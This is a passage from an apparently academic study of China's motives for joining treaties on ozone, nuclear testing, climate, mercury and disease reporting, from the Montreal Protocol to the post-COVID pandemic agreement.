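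Tobacco growers would also save money, a co-benefit unrelated to the ozone layer. Instead of sterilising seedbeds, they could raise seedlings in trays floating on water, away from diseased soil. According to the plan, this would cut their running costs by about $27 million. Not all growers had already switched, perhaps because the equipment was expensive and they could use it only once a season, as the seedlings took seven weeks to grow and the transplanting period lasted only four or five. The fund would pay the initial cost of switching.

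It is less certain that this arrangement caused the accession. The plan's cover has dates in August 2002, eight months before China joined, but the text describes ratification as complete and the schedule is based on approval in November 2003, so someone revised the plan after the decision. An earlier draft may have reassured the opponents, or they may have dropped their objections first and negotiated their share afterwards.

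Trade is another possible motive. The 1997 amendment barred its members from trading methyl bromide with countries outside the Copenhagen Amendment. UNIDO's plan put China's 2002 consumption at 1,087.8 tonnes and its production at 744 tonnes, both weighted by ozone damage. The protocol usually defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so these figures would mean that China imported nearly a third of its supply. The true share is uncertain, because China Daily's *China to ban ozone-harming chemical* (2003) reports a much larger total output, just over 3,500 tons, and the protocol excludes some uses from its count. The Federal Register (2003) shows that the United States published its rule enforcing the trade ban in July 2003, three months after China's accession. The American rule therefore cannot have prompted China to join, though China could have anticipated the ban.

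When India ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol, a government spokesman said that ratification would bring trade benefits, technology and funding for projects on methyl bromide and other chemicals (Rediff, *Govt ratifies amendments to Montreal Protocol*, 2003). China faced the same rules at the same time, so India's stated reasons make it more plausible that Beijing had similar motives, but they don't prove it.

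Waiting longer would also have left less time to make the 20 per cent cut due in 2005. The freeze was no longer an obstacle, because China's 2002 consumption was already slightly below the required 1,106.6 tonnes.

After joining the treaty, China cut its methyl bromide use faster than required. The figures below, again in weighted tonnes, come from UNIDO's *Final Report for the Implementation of the National Phase-out of Methyl Bromide-China* (2009).

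| Year | Tobacco | Other farming | Stored goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 427.8 | 534.0 | 126.0 | 1,087.8 |
| 2004 | 227.8 | 534.0 | 52.2 | 814.0 |
| 2005 | 54.0 | 534.0 | 32.1 | 620.1 |
| 2006 | 21.0 | 282.1 | 7.0 | 310.0 |
| 2007 | 32.4 | 351.7 | 0 | 384.1 |
| 2008 | 0 | 378.8 | 0 | 378.8 |

By 2005 the total was 44 per cent below the baseline, more than twice the required cut. Most of the reduction came from tobacco. The tobacco monopoly added its own money to build greenhouses, and growers found the new method more profitable. The fund approved another $10.7 million, including $4 million from Italy, to complete the cuts in tobacco and the rest of agriculture. Cuts came more slowly in other farming, partly because the first phase had left out strawberries and tomatoes. The figure for other farming in the first three years is exactly the permitted maximum, which suggests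 it was estimated rather than measured.

The tobacco case bears on whether the refrigerator makers switched because of their export customers or because they were larger and better informed than the foam makers. Chinese tobacco sells mainly at home, so foreign buyers put no pressure on the growers. They converted quickly because the tobacco monopoly was powerful enough to distribute the money and teach the new method across the industry. The monopoly had earlier opposed the amendment, but it carried it out very effectively once it dropped its opposition.

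The domestic explanation accounts for the long delay, which the treaty's general popularity and the science of ozone loss did little to shorten. It explains the accession less well, because tobacco growers gained a co-benefit but vegetable farmers mostly did not, and the plan depended on foreign grants to pay the initial costs.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Members give up testing new warhead designs, which is a greater sacrifice for a country with less testing experience. China had carried out 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000.

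Governments negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. Russia, France and the United States had by then announced pauses in testing, although France broke its pause with six final explosions. China continued to test once or twice a year during the talks (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*). It then signed with the other four established nuclear powers when the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

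In *Social States* (2008), Johnston uses China's record in security institutions between 1980 and 2000 to ask why states sometimes cooperate against their material interests. Ambrosetti (2009), reviewing the book, describes the puzzle as why a rising power joined arms control bodies that offered it no increase in relative power and might restrict its use of the power it had. Johnston's answer is socialisation, which he divides into three processes.

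Mimicking is when a newcomer copies other members because it does not yet know how to behave. Persuasion changes what people believe. Social influence works through approval and embarrassment, so someone may conform for status while privately disagreeing. Johnston looks for these processes in the attitudes of the Chinese diplomats who took part in the test ban talks and other negotiations. In her review, Rosemary Foot stresses that he studies how an institution affects the individuals and groups who work in it, and how they then try to influence policy at home. He does not claim that a whole state acquires new beliefs.

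Social influence is the process that matters most for the test ban. Suppose a Chinese delegate thinks more tests would be useful but has spent two years among governments that regard an end to testing as the mark of a responsible nuclear power. Once the other four recognized nuclear powers are ready to sign, China would be alone in refusing. The delegate can report that refusal would damage China's standing, and the leaders may decide that this is worse than losing future tests. Nobody has paid China, threatened it or changed its view of nuclear weapons. Concern for reputation outweighs the loss of future tests with little help from other motives.

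*Coercive Engagement*, a later study of American policy towards China, accepts that the treaty harmed China's weapons programme and that the United States offered no side payment, but disagrees about how the pressure worked. It proposes "rhetorical coercion", in which other governments hold a state to its own public promises until it can no longer act against them without obvious hypocrisy. On this account, Chinese leaders signed because their earlier promises had trapped them, whether or not they cared about other diplomats' approval.

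The two accounts imply different evidence. If Johnston is right, Chinese officials should worry about praise and isolation even where China has made no earlier promise. If the leaders had trapped themselves, pressure should succeed only where foreigners can quote specific commitments. *Coercive Engagement* refers to China's language of "peaceful rise" and "peaceful development", but Chinese leaders took up those slogans only in the 2000s, well after the signature. A promise from October 1993 fits the second account better. After one of its tests, China said that it would work to conclude a test ban no later than 1996. Other governments could quote that promise, but China may have made it out of concern for its image.

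A stronger challenge to Johnston's account is that China may have received something for signing after all. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, mentions a New York Times report that the American defence secretary, William Perry, offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests by computer in 1994 in return for its signature. If Perry made that offer and China accepted it, China gained a valuable benefit from signing. But the article reports the offer second-hand and doesn't show that China agreed to it or received the technology, so it justifies searching the archives but not rejecting Johnston's account.

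The same article suggests that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would let it stop testing. This explanation doesn't require a secret bargain. By testing until the treaty was nearly ready, China could finish the experiments it considered most urgent, so the ban would restrict it less in September 1996 than it would have in 1994. But China would still have given up an option for which it had no obvious replacement, so it needed some benefit to make signing worthwhile.

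China might also have wanted the treaty to restrain other countries, especially India. That would be a security gain but hardly a domestic one. Its value was also doubtful by the time China signed, because India had blocked the text in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three (figures from The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*), but India has never signed.

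China has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which can enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear technology, including China, ratify it. The Strategist blames Chinese stubbornness more than India for the treaty's continued lack of legal force. The United States has not ratified it either. *Shaking the Rust Off the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Ratification Process* (2020) argues that ratifying would help both countries meet their disarmament commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

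Sceptics can therefore say that China improved its reputation while accepting much less constraint than the full treaty would impose. It keeps a legal route back to testing, and foreign experts cannot demand the on-site inspections that would follow entry into force. It can also blame the delay on the United States, which has not ratified either. This is what one would expect of a government that responded to social influence without being persuaded: it signed while everyone was watching, then delayed ratification when it was not alone in doing so.

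Still, the signature was more than symbolic, because China accepted the treaty's main practical burden, an end to nuclear testing, without ratifying. Johnson wrote in 2013 that no signatory had carried out a nuclear test explosion since signing.

China signed the test ban but refused the 1997 landmine treaty, although the army stood to lose weapons under both and neither offered much to other Chinese interests. Reputation explains this difference more easily than domestic gains do. China would have been alone among the five nuclear powers if it had rejected the test ban, whereas the United States and Russia also stayed out of the landmine treaty. Domestic gains could still explain the difference if the army valued its mines more than further tests.

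### Kyoto and the sale of carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Developing countries had no limits, and China had resisted any suggestion that they should accept some. China signed in 1998 and ratified in 2002. This fits the domestic explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the treaty required so little of China that its government could have joined whether it feared climate change or was indifferent to it.

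Kyoto also gave China a way to earn money. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a company in a developing country could run a project that reduced emissions and sell the reduction as credits. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another gas with the same warming effect. A government or company in an industrialised country could buy the credit and count it towards its own limit. The buyer saved money if cutting a tonne of emissions was cheaper in China than at home.

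The number of credits depended on how much lower emissions were than they would have been without the project. For example, a hypothetical wind farm that produces 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year avoids 90,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the power stations it replaces would have emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. It earns 90,000 credits, which bring in €900,000 a year at €10 each. An approved auditor had to check the plan before the mechanism's board registered it, and the measured reductions had to be checked before the board issued any credits.

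The owner also had to show that the project was "additional", meaning it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. If the wind farm was going to be built anyway, selling its reductions would let the buyer emit more without any extra cut in emissions in China. The rule thus required sellers to argue that the gains at home were too small to justify the project on their own.

That was awkward for China, whose government was promoting wind power for its own reasons. Officials set the price that wind farms received for their electricity, which influenced whether a project looked profitable without credits. In late 2009 the board refused to register ten Chinese wind farms because it was concerned about falling electricity prices, which could make projects appear to need the credits. An outsider could not easily tell whether the prices had fallen because turbines had become cheaper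 or because China wanted the projects to qualify.

China became by far the largest seller of credits, with about half of all registered projects and about 60 per cent of the credits issued by the end of 2012. The state directed some of the income towards its own priorities. It took 65 per cent of the revenue from credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, but only 2 per cent from favoured projects such as renewable energy. It also required Chinese parties to hold a majority stake in any company that ran a project.

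This money was a side payment, since it existed only because other countries had promised to limit their emissions. The timing suggests it was not the reason China joined. When China ratified in 2002, Kyoto was not yet in force, the market had barely begun, and Chinese officials had been wary of a scheme that might let rich countries avoid cuts at home. The prospect of income may have helped, but a treaty that did not cap China's emissions was acceptable even if the credits proved worthless.

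The income from credits does explain why China became such an active participant. By the end of 2012, the price of a credit had dropped below €1, and the European Union was closing its market to new projects outside the poorest countries. Yet China's wind capacity roughly doubled over the next three years. The credits had helped some early projects, but domestic subsidies, demand for electricity and a turbine industry that needed orders kept construction going. Because China could build wind farms without accepting a national limit on emissions, these interests gave it no reason to accept one.

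### Mercury and the split with India

Mercury damages the nervous system. It escapes from coal-fired power stations, metal smelters and small gold mines, and some of it travels around the world before it falls to earth. China was the largest emitter when negotiations began in 2010, and much of the mercury from its chimneys landed in China. Governments completed the text of the Minamata Convention in January 2013. China signed that October and ratified in 2016.

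In *Splitting the South* (2016), Leah Stokes, Amanda Giang and Noelle Selin followed the negotiations and compared China and India, which began with similar positions, to find differences that could explain why they later diverged. Both countries relied on coal, were suspicious of binding limits on emissions, and belonged to the bloc of developing countries that usually negotiated together. As the talks went on, China became more willing to accept controls, while India remained more resistant.

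Stokes, Giang and Selin explain the split by three domestic conditions. The first is resources and regulatory politics, including what each government already required of its industries. The second is development constraints. India was poorer and had far more people without electricity, so it was harder for India to accept measures that made coal power more expensive. The third is scientific and technological capacity. A country with its own measurements and engineers can estimate what a proposed limit would cost, and may have firms able to supply the equipment.

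Air-pollution policy was important because the equipment that cleans power stations' exhaust also removes some of the mercury. Chinese plants were installing scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and filters to catch soot. In 2011 China issued new standards for power stations that included a limit on mercury. Few Indian plants had scrubbers, so a mercury rule could mean that India had to buy them.

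The convention made this overlap easier to use. New power stations and smelters must use the best available techniques, but governments can choose from several measures for existing ones. One option is a strategy to control several pollutants together that brings "co-benefits" for controlling mercury. A government in China's position could therefore count much of the work it was doing for other reasons toward compliance.

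China was going to install most of the scrubbers whether or not it joined the Minamata Convention, so it did not join to obtain cleaner air. The scrubbers lowered the cost of joining rather than adding to the domestic gain. This is consistent with the weak form of the explanation, because domestic policy still affects how much China is willing to promise, but it is inaccurate to say simply that China joined for the domestic gain. Joining had come to cost little, and the treaty offered some extra protection from mercury and a better reputation.

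The treatment of China's plastics industry fits this reading, because the promises were weaker where domestic policy had not already met the cost. Many Chinese factories made vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, from coal with a catalyst containing mercury, and the air-pollution programme offered no ready-made solution. The convention required members to halve the mercury used per unit of production by 2020, compared with 2010, but set no fixed date for ending the process. That would depend on a later finding that mercury-free catalysts had become technically and economically feasible.

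The comparison between China and India is more informative for the mercury talks than for the ozone treaty, where the offer of a fund changed both countries' positions at the same time. In the mercury talks, the two countries faced the same proposals and could expect help from the same funds, but their positions diverged, so a foreign offer common to both cannot explain the difference.

Two cases are still too few to separate all the possible causes. China was richer than India, had more scrubbers and mercury specialists, and may have cared more about its standing, and these advantages tended to occur together. A country with modern scrubbers but little mercury research, or the reverse, would help to show which mattered most.

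### Which cases support the explanation

Minamata is the best evidence for the domestic explanation, because domestic differences explain a change that foreign offers cannot. Kyoto also fits, since China's refusal of an emissions cap shows that it put growth first, but it is weak evidence because we can learn very little from China's membership.

The methyl bromide case supports one half of the explanation. Two domestic organisations kept China out for a decade, and the environment agency could not overrule them. China decided to join when foreign money was available to pay for the changes they feared. The tobacco industry waited for a grant before realising its growers' savings, which suggests that those savings were not the decisive gain.

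The test ban is evidence against the strong form of the claim, that China joins only for gains at home. China gave up useful tests, no Chinese industry or ministry is known to have gained from the treaty, and the only report of a payment is a second-hand newspaper story. If archives show that Perry's offer was real and that China accepted it, side payments would replace reputation as the explanation, but the case would still not support the strong form. The weak form is easier to defend, because the weapons programme kept testing until the last months of the talks and China can still choose not to ratify.

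## Disease reporting from SARS to the pandemic agreement, 2003 to 2026

International rules on disease mainly require countries to share information, whereas the nuclear test ban prohibits weapons tests and the ozone and mercury treaties control certain chemicals. A country that finds an unusual outbreak must tell others quickly, even though the news may bring travel bans, lost trade and blame. Prompt reports mostly benefit other countries, so whether China reports promptly reveals more about its motives than its spending on laboratories does.

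### SARS and the reversal of April 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a form of pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes the early response in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Experts from the province and the national health ministry investigated that January and finished a report on the 27th. It was top secret, and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The provincial health bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

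Under the rules on state secrets, an outbreak remained secret until the health ministry or a body it had authorised announced it, so a doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked prosecution. Guangdong's officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong.

By 8 February 2003, people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were texting each other about a "deadly flu". Three days later, officials announced 305 cases in the province, and the city government said the illness was under control. The provincial propaganda bureau stopped further coverage on 23 February. By the end of the month, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 patients were health workers. According to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010), the virus began to spread globally after an infected traveller from Guangdong reached a Hong Kong hotel on 21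 February.

SARS reached a Beijing hospital by 2 March, just before the National People's Congress met to install a new government under Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao. City officials hid the scale of the outbreak from the public and the Party leadership. Military hospitals warned their doctors about the disease but told them to keep quiet in case the news disturbed the congress.

Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, exposed the concealment. After hearing the health minister say the disease was under control, he wrote to two television stations. They did nothing, and Time magazine then published his account. The first three figures below come from the Hoover Institution and the last from Chan and colleagues.

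| Date in 2003 | Source of the figure | SARS in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Zhang Wenkang, health minister | 12 cases, three deaths |
| 9 April | Ma Xiaowei, vice-minister | 22 cases, four deaths |
| 9 April | Jiang Yanyong | At least 120 cases in three military hospitals |
| 20 April | Health ministry | About nine times the previous day's number of confirmed cases |

On 2 April the World Health Organization (WHO) advised people not to travel to Hong Kong or Guangdong. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, warned officials against hiding cases and demanded accurate reports. Three days later the leadership dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. The State Council sent inspectors to 26 provinces, and by the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. The epidemic had begun to fade by then. It had infected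 more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349.

The leaders faced an epidemic in the capital, the travel advisory, foreign press coverage and Jiang's disclosure within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell which prompted them to act. The State Council met on the day of the advisory and still declared the disease under control, relying on a health ministry briefing. The Party's warning came eight days after Time published Jiang's account. This suggests that learning officials had misled them mattered to the leaders at least as much as foreign criticism did, though the number of patients had also grown by then.

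Beijing's leaders needed openness, whatever other countries wanted, because they could not fight an epidemic that their own officials were hiding from them. Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) describes a lecture that an adviser named Zeng gave Hu and other leaders on 28 April 2003. Zeng recalled that people in Guangdong had known the province's true number of cases while people in Beijing had not.

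### What the leaders feared and what they built

Wen told a cabinet meeting that public health, reform, development, stability and China's international image were all at stake. The estimated economic loss was modest. The Asian Development Bank put it at $6.1 billion, or 0.5 per cent of China's national income for 2003, and Huang cites an estimate of 0.7 percentage points. Chan and colleagues argue that even a small decline alarmed a government that prioritised growth and stability.

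Unrest was a more immediate worry. Thousands in a town near Tianjin ransacked a building because they believed the authorities would put SARS patients there. In Zhejiang province, several thousand people protested violently against the quarantine of six people who had returned from Beijing. Huang calls SARS the leadership's worst social and political crisis since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. In Weiss and Wallace's terms, disease had become a central issue because it threatened growth and public safety.

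The government set up a national SARS fund of 2 billion yuan (about $250 million), and local governments added 7 billion. The national government invested another 6.8 billion in a three-tier network of disease-control centres. Public health spending almost doubled between 2002 and 2006, according to Chan and colleagues. Much of that increase came from economic growth, since spending rose only from 0.75 per cent of national income in 2002 to 0.89 per cent in 2007.

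The online reporting system was a more direct response to the concealment. It launched in 2004 and covered 37 diseases, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*, a comparison of China's responses to the three diseases. It let hospitals report suspected cases straight to the health ministry and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), without waiting for local officials to pass them on.

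The system gave Beijing information about its own provinces, which would have been useful even if no other country had cared about SARS. It also made international reporting easier, because China would already have most of the facts that other countries might want. But the central government could still decide when to release them.

### What the International Health Regulations require

China broke no WHO reporting rules when it concealed SARS, because the 1969 regulations then in force required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO had been revising them since 1995, and the epidemic made the work more urgent.

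Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), a government must report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. It must assess any other event against four criteria: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets at least two of these, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and then keep sending accurate and detailed information.

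An unexplained pneumonia like the one in Guangdong in January 2003 would have met this test. It was unusual, and it was serious enough for the province and the ministry to send investigators. Officials would not have needed to identify the virus first.

The regulations also let WHO use reports from doctors, journalists and other unofficial sources and ask governments to verify them. Members must build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend measures, but cannot punish a government that withholds information or send investigators without its consent.

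WHO's members adopted the regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in 2007. The regulations bind every member that does not object by a deadline, so governments do not have to sign or ratify them. China joined by not objecting, which reveals little about its motives. Its position during the negotiations is better evidence.

### How China negotiated

China had strong reasons to take part, according to *China's position in negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Huang, 2014). SARS had damaged its image, and Wen had acknowledged that countries could control such diseases only by working together. China sent 12, 15 and 17 delegates to the three negotiating sessions, while India sent three to each.

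The health ministry, the foreign ministry and the quarantine authority were the only Chinese agencies that took part. None of them expected to lose from the new rules. Health and quarantine officials would have more work, but they could use it to ask for larger budgets, much as the environment agency had gained staff and money from the ozone programme.

The Chinese delegation's main concern was sovereignty. It initially opposed a list of diseases that governments would always have to report, and it resisted letting WHO send investigators without consent. It thought of unofficial reports as rumours, but later accepted WHO's use of them once the text referred to "sources other than notifications or consultations".

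Huang concludes that domestic economic interests played no significant part, and that sovereignty became the dominant concern because no powerful lobby was involved. This is a problem for the domestic explanation. China wanted better disease control, but it could build its online system without a treaty and had begun to do so before the negotiations ended. The regulations added modest gains for two agencies, protection from outbreaks abroad, and a chance to repair China's reputation.

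The tobacco convention, which WHO's members negotiated between 2000 and 2003, shows how a strong domestic opponent could change China's position. The tobacco industry supplied 8 per cent of the government's annual revenue in 2002, and the State Tobacco Monopoly had a representative in China's delegation. The monopoly fought graphic warnings on cigarette packets and provisions on liability, and Huang partly attributes the convention's weaker text to China's lack of support for these measures. China still signed and ratified the convention. The health ministry supported both agreements, but only the tobacco convention set it against an industry that expected to lose money.

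### Taiwan

Taiwan was China's most difficult issue in the negotiations over the International Health Regulations (IHR). Beijing claims the island as part of its territory and feared a separate signature would imply statehood. It invited Taiwanese experts to join its delegation and opposed a Nicaraguan amendment that would have let non-members sign. Sha Zukang, the ambassador who led the delegation at the first two sessions, said sovereignty mattered more than health and warned that "the future IHR has no universality without China's participation".

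Kastner and colleagues would expect an indispensable state to bargain this way. WHO could not build a global warning system without China, so Sha could threaten to withhold China's support. He used that leverage to limit Taiwan's role, whereas in the ozone talks China had used its leverage to obtain money.

Keeping Taiwan out also harmed public health. During SARS, WHO sent three officials to the island on 3 May 2003, with Beijing's consent, 11 days after a major outbreak began there. An agreement between China and WHO in May 2005 allowed Taiwanese experts to take part in technical activities, but WHO needed the Chinese health ministry's approval to invite them or to send its own experts to Taiwan.

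Taiwan's access to WHO then varied with its relations with Beijing. *The limits of global health diplomacy* describes how Taiwan became an observer at the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, in 2009 under the name "Chinese Taipei". According to Devdiscourse's *China says it won't allow Taiwan to attend WHO's annual assembly*, Taiwan attended until 2016. China has blocked it since 2017 because Taiwan's later presidents have rejected the position that both sides belong to "one China". In May 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it had approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO activities over the past year and that Taiwan could exchange information freely under the regulations. But Taiwan's access has depended on who won its elections, so disease control alone does not determine Beijing's policy.

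### Fast reporting in 2013

China's response to swine flu in 2009 showed how much SARS had changed its leaders' priorities. Wen called a cabinet meeting on the disease before China had reported a case. China also quarantined travellers from Mexico, and WHO asked it to justify the measure. The government acted vigorously to protect people in China, but its response caused some hardship for foreigners.

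H7N9 was a harder test because the outbreak began in China. This bird flu virus was not known to have infected people until three patients, two in Shanghai and one in Anhui province, fell ill between 19 February and mid-March 2013. China CDC identified the virus on 29 March. Two days later, China notified WHO, announced the cases and published the genetic sequences, which let foreign laboratories start work on tests and vaccines. By the end of May, China had confirmed more than 130 cases.

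China reported promptly even though it had a large poultry industry to protect, and this openness was expensive for farmers. Shanghai and other cities closed live poultry markets, and demand collapsed. UN experts put the economic loss at about $6.5 billion, slightly more than the Asian Development Bank's estimate for SARS, though the two estimates may not be strictly comparable.

H7N9 was also easier to report than an unexplained pneumonia. New influenza viruses were on the list of diseases that governments must always report, and China had a strong influenza laboratory. The virus came from birds and did not spread readily between people, so it was harder to blame officials for losing control. The National People's Congress had closed on 17 March, 12 days before China CDC identified the virus, so officials did not have to choose between reporting it and protecting the meeting.

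China's quick reporting of H7N9 in 2013 shows that it could report promptly, but not that it would always do so. Its later cooperation on the virus was less impressive. In 2018 American officials complained that China had withheld H7N9 samples from them for more than a year.

### COVID-19 and the first three weeks of January 2020

China had better laboratories and a faster reporting system in 2019 than in 2003. The table compares its early disclosures in the three outbreaks.

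| | SARS | H7N9 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known illness | November 2002 | February 2013 | Around the second week of December 2019 |
| First public announcement of cases | 87 days later | 40 days later | About three weeks later |
| Publication of the genome | Foreign laboratories, April 2003 | Two days after China CDC identified the virus | At least nine days after a Chinese laboratory had sequenced it |

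By the first measure China did best with COVID-19, although its officials did not fully control the timing. Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm in late December. On 30 December the city health commission's internal notices leaked online, and one doctor, Li Wenliang, warned former classmates about a disease like SARS. The commission announced 27 cases the next day. WHO staff found the announcement online and asked China to verify it, and China replied on 3 January.

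Progress towards openness then stalled. Police reprimanded Li for spreading rumours. The National Health Commission, which had replaced the health ministry, told laboratories not to publish findings without permission and to hand over or destroy samples. It later said the order on samples was for biosafety, which could explain the destruction but not the ban on publishing without permission.

Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January. One scientist had submitted a nearly complete sequence on 28 December to an American database, which did not publish it because the submission lacked technical details. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released a sequence through an Australian colleague on 11 January, and Chinese authorities released others soon afterwards. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory on 12 January for what they called rectification.

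The sequence was immediately useful to foreign laboratories, which began designing tests and vaccines. But China shared it days later than it could have, and only after a scientist had acted without clear permission.

The authorities were slower to say that the virus spread between people. Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, reported no new cases for most of the province's annual political meetings in mid-January. On 14 January, according to leaked internal documents, Ma Xiaowei privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. Ma, who had vouched for Beijing's figures in 2003, now headed the National Health Commission. An official expert first publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January, and the government closed off Wuhan on the 23rd.

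An independent panel that WHO set up to review the pandemic concluded in 2021 that local and national Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticised WHO for being slow to declare an emergency. Uncertainty about a new disease caused some of the delay, but the orders to keep quiet were deliberate.

### The dispute over the virus's origins

The two main explanations for how the pandemic began are that the virus passed to people from animals, possibly at Wuhan's Huanan market, or that it escaped during research. Many virologists consider an animal origin more likely, but investigators lack the data to settle the question.

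An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 and worked with Chinese scientists. It asked for anonymised records of 174 patients who had fallen ill in December 2019, but received summaries instead. Chinese officials cited privacy law and said the visitors had been able to see some of the data. The joint report called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the possibility needed further investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data.

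WHO proposed a second phase of its study of the virus's origins that included audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China rejected the plan in July 2021. In early 2023 foreign scientists found genetic data from the Huanan market that Chinese researchers had posted in a shared database. The data showed traces of wild animals and the virus in the same part of the market, but they soon disappeared from public view. Tedros, WHO's director-general, said China should have shared them three years earlier.

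A later group of WHO advisers reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. They could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale or information about laboratory safety. In April 2025, the Chinese government had published a paper defending its record and suggesting that investigators look for the origin in the United States.

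Withholding these data does not show which explanation is correct. A government might hide a laboratory accident, or its failure to control a wildlife trade it had promised to police after SARS. It might also refuse to cooperate because it did not know what investigators would find.

### Why the interest in public health did not produce openness

COVID-19 threatened China before any other country, and an early warning would have saved Chinese lives. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021) describes the outbreak as a test of the reforms that followed SARS. China had the laboratories and the online system, so a lack of equipment cannot explain most of the delay.

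Local officials' incentives partly explain why some outbreaks go unreported. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city official who reports a suspected outbreak loses 2 units through cancelled meetings, lost business and annoyed superiors. An official who hides it loses nothing if the outbreak dies out, but 20 units if it spreads and investigators discover the concealment. The official is better off reporting only if the chance of both spread and discovery is above 10 per cent.

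If China as a whole would lose 1,000 in an epidemic but only 2 by reporting early and preventing it, reporting is worthwhile whenever the chance of spread is above 0.2 per cent. The central government would therefore want to know about an outbreak with a 5 per cent chance of spreading, but the official would be better off hiding it.

If the penalty for hiding an outbreak rose from 20 to 200, the official would report once the chance exceeded 1 per cent. But punishing officials for having an outbreak at all would discourage reporting. If it raised the cost of reporting from 2 to 8 while the penalty for hiding stayed at 20, the official would report only when the chance exceeded 40 per cent. The Institute of Medicine volume describes this problem in 2003, when local officials had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for SARS cases. Huang warned that the pledges made deception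 more likely.

The online system was meant to let hospitals bypass local officials. According to press accounts from early 2020, hospitals in Wuhan instead consulted those officials before reporting the new pneumonia. A doctor who works for a city hospital may not want to report without city officials' approval, even if the software allows it.

National leaders also contributed to the delay. Wuhan's mayor said on state television on 27 January that he could release information only with authorisation. He had reason to shift the blame, but his description of the law was plausible. *Declining Public Health Protections within Autocratic Regimes*, a polemical article from the first months of the pandemic, accuses President Xi Jinping of knowing about the virus for two weeks while the government suppressed information. Xi's published speech partly supports the dates, since he said he had issued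 instructions on the outbreak on 7 January, 13 days before the public warning about human transmission. The speech does not show how much he knew about the danger.

In February the leadership replaced the Party chiefs of Hubei and Wuhan and dismissed two provincial health officials. As in 2003, it could present the failure as local. The punishments may have discouraged future concealment, but they also showed other officials that an outbreak could end their careers.

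Fear of blame explains the dispute over COVID-19's origins better than local incentives do, because by 2021 the central government controlled the data. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China soon imposed tariffs on Australian barley and later wine, officially for trade reasons. Critics in the United States demanded compensation, and in March 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion in a case about hoarding protective equipment. Missouri may never collect, but the judgment shows why Beijing might see more disclosure as a legal and political risk.

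China had already opposed investigations without consent during the negotiations of 2004 and 2005, so its appeal to sovereignty was not invented for COVID-19. But sovereignty does not explain why China withheld patient records even after consenting to the 2021 visit, or why the authorities kept information from China's own public.

Weiss's work on foreign pressure helps to explain why criticism had different effects in 2003 and after 2020. During SARS, WHO and the foreign press exposed facts that some officials had hidden from the leadership, so the leaders could agree with the critics and dismiss those responsible. The demands for an inquiry into COVID-19 targeted the leadership and came during a bitter dispute with the United States, so Chinese officials had little to gain from supporting them.

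### The amended regulations and the pandemic agreement

After COVID-19, governments negotiated amendments to the International Health Regulations and a separate pandemic agreement. *China and the WHO pandemic treaty* (Huang, Jiang and Kumah, 2024) analyses every statement that Chinese delegates made in public sessions of the talks on the agreement up to October 2023. China supported sharing information and pathogens, but wanted countries that report new diseases to be protected from stigma. It asked for WHO investigations to require consent and for compliance rules to respect sovereignty. It also wanted richer countries to help poorer ones with money and technology.

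One draft would have obliged states to ensure that their activities did not "cause damage" to other countries. China suggested that states should instead give due consideration to other countries' interests. After the outbreak in Wuhan, China had good reason to prefer a weaker duty, although many governments dislike open-ended liability.

WHO's members adopted the amendments by consensus in June 2024. The amendments create a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help governments carry out the regulations. The committee cannot punish anyone, which fits China's preference for non-invasive oversight. Most members had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, and the United States did so. For most of the others, the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. For the few states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments from 2022, the corresponding dates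 were in March and September 2026 (WHO, 2024). China joined the consensus in 2024 and does not appear to have rejected the amendments, but because they bind every member that does not reject them, its acceptance is again weak evidence of enthusiasm.

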